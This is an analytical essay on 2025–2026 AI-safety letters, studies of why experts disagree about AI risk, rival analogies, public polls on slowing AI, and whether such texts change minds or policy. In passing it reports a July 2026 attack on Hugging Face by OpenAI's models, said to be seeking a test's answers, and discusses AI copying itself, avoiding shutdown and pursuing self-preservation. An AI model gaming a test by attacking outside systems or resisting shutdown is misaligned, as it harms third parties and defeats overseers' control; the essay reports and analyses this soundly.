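A signature is stronger evidence of someone's beliefs if they took a risk by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed this letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So an OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with management, and at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, doing so might even have helped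 a person's reputation. The financial effect is unclear, because employees who own shares could lose money if pacing AI development delayed new products, or gain if it kept rivals from catching up. Almost a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, which suggests some saw a risk, though others may just value their privacy.

Employees of Google and OpenAI took a bigger risk in February 2026, when they publicly asked their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google. The employees wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their appeal repeats the common-knowledge argument, but granting their request could cost their employers money. Far fewer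 people signed, and OpenAI won its own military contract at about the same time.

People who sign the same text can also want different things. Seventy signatories of the pacing letter left public comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one. Dean Ball, who had called the Statement on Superintelligence silly, signed this letter as an OpenAI employee. He doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

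### Why informed people disagree

One explanation for the wider dispute is that neither side has properly heard the other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The other 11 were worried experts, recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group spent 31.

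| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

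The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for their disagreement. They agreed that very capable AI was coming, and nearly agreed on the chance that it would eventually go badly, but disagreed about how soon. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted demonstrations. The worried group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

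The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so an answer they thought unlikely could change their views much more. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted. But according to OpenAI, the models were looking for the answers to a test, so the incident is better evidence of dangerous ability than of a lasting drive for power.

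A commenter on the study's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments than people who predict more of the same. Another agreed, but thought an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably weak. The forecasters' record doesn't settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from an earlier, larger project and found that, by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate and had both underestimated AI progress.

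Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

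Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. The data fit that explanation, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject. The relationship is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

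Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse discussion of AI's risks in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and compared optimists with pessimists. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if an optimist and a pessimist settled their other differences. On existential risk, 40% of these were about causes, such as whether training produces unwanted goals, and 26% were about forecasts. Current facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%, both well below their share of the guests' discussion. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

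If this is right, much of the abuse in these texts doesn't address the actual disagreement. Calling opponents an apocalyptic cult, or tracing their ideas to eugenics, doesn't show whether a trained system will resist correction. But podcast guests don't represent the whole debate. Critics who concentrate on present harms may well disagree with AI companies about values, especially about who should hold power. Koçak and colleagues also found that values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people dispute what a real relationship is.

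### Analogies, "we" and the burden of proof

The extinction statement compares AI with nuclear war, and Leo Gao's comment on the pacing letter compares self-improving AI with a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison makes treaties, inspectors and state control seem natural. It fits the training of frontier models fairly well, because training takes rare equipment that is hard to hide. It fits a finished open-weight model poorly because, unlike with uranium, anyone can copy it.

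Writers can draw different conclusions from the same analogy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity to suggest that change will be gradual and take decades. Laura Weidinger of Google uses the comparison to argue for caution, writing that if AI will be "as transformational as electricity", people should be intentional about introducing it.

Both sides also draw on the history of flight. Zuckerberg wants outsiders to be free to invent, and cites the bicycle makers who believed people could fly. Amodei wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Each lesson is sound for a different stage of aviation. The Wright brothers mostly risked their own lives, while an airliner carries hundreds of passengers who can't check the engines. The analogy supports Zuckerberg only for experiments that endanger nobody except the inventor, and a frontier model with hundreds of millions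 of users is more like the airliner.

The texts often use "we" without making clear who is supposed to act. When the pause letter asks whether "we" should risk losing control of civilisation, it means humanity, as opposed to "unelected tech leaders". In Andreessen's "We believe", "we" is a movement that the reader can join, but in his "We win, they lose" it is the United States. In the pacing letter, "we" are the employees, who ask their government to act but make no commitments of their own. The 2015 letter called for AI to "do what we want", which was easy to accept as long as nobody had to say whose wishes would count if people wanted different things.

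Wording also affects who bears the burden of proof. In the Statement on Superintelligence, the words "not lifted before" put the burden on developers, because the ban stays in place if scientists can't agree. The word "premature" in the open-weights letter puts it on regulators, who must first show that the time for restrictions has come. Andreessen goes further by calling preventable deaths from delay "a form of murder", which means that caution must be justified. The employees avoid the question by asking only for the option to slow down.

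### How brevity and vagueness widen a coalition

Every extra claim in a letter gives someone a reason not to sign. If a letter makes ten independent claims and 90% of readers agree with each one, only about 35% will agree with all ten. People can sign despite disagreeing, as Struckman and Kupiec found with the pause letter, but then their signatures are weaker evidence that they agree with the text. A 22-word statement avoids most of this problem because it has room for few claims.

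Vague wording achieves something similar in a longer text. Nate Soares objected to the phrase "emerging risks" in the pacing letter, which can mean this year's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz thinks "emerging risks" is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends it. He prefers Soares's version but believes the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories, whereas "pace" doesn't suggest a halt.

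The list's success suggests he is right about the tactics, but Soares is right that they have a drawback. A legislator who reads the letter learns that over a thousand insiders are worried, but not whether they want a chip registry, a treaty or a limit on research. One signatory, Lauren Deason of Meta, commented that people need much more clarity about what pacing means.

### What the public says it wants

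Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that they want AI to slow down. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 voters polled by YouGov in July 2023 agreed with the text of the extinction statement. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed a year later. A summary of polls by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) lists an August 2023 finding that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needs to slow down.

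Polls also show majority support for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025 favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Another 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure. The question presented the pause as a proposal from "some experts", and mentioning experts on only one side probably raised support. In the Future of Life Institute's poll that autumn, 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe, 73% wanted slow and heavily regulated development, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

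Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the pollsters behind AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Safety standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%.

A campaigner could use this poll to claim that 63% of voters support a ban, and an opponent could use it to claim 21%. The finding that very few people want no rules at all depends least on such choices.

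The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules, but other organizations' polls also find public concern about AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 71% said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. The general direction of opinion is therefore not a product of leading questions by campaigners. But none of these questions measures how much people care, or whether they would still want a pause if it delayed a medicine they needed.

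### Whether the texts change minds or policy

The polls can't show that letters caused this opinion. Their questions differ too much to reveal a trend, and people were also using AI products and reading about accidents. Experiments are more informative. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction slightly strengthened people's belief that AI could cause it. Field also gave experts one of four short readings, including an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

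Kestin and Soares measured the effect of more intensive exposure to the arguments. In March 2026, Soares presented the case for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because respondents chose from broad ranges, and it moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 respondents who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

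Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison group. It asked its final questions straight after the event, so it can't show that the change lasted. But it fits Field's result, since arguments seem to persuade newcomers more than people who have already thought about the subject.

Signatures can persuade experts in a way that a letter's text doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo already knew the pacing letter's arguments, but he became more optimistic about a good outcome largely because so many employees had signed it. Jeff Klingner of Google signed in the hope that once people in China, the United States and the laboratories know that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

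The effect on policy is harder to isolate. The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so the letter may have reflected the companies' lobbying as much as it prompted it. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause some training. However, the Hugging Face attack gave them a more immediate reason than the letter did. The accord that six companies signed at the White House that month did not limit the speed of development.

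One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, when OpenAI's staff helped force the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI couldn't run without them, but the US government can ignore Anthropic's engineers much more easily. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, replied that such letters are still very useful, because politicians know they can't judge the technology themselves and a credible list of signatories gives them political cover to act. That would help politicians who already want to act, but it gives others little reason to do so.
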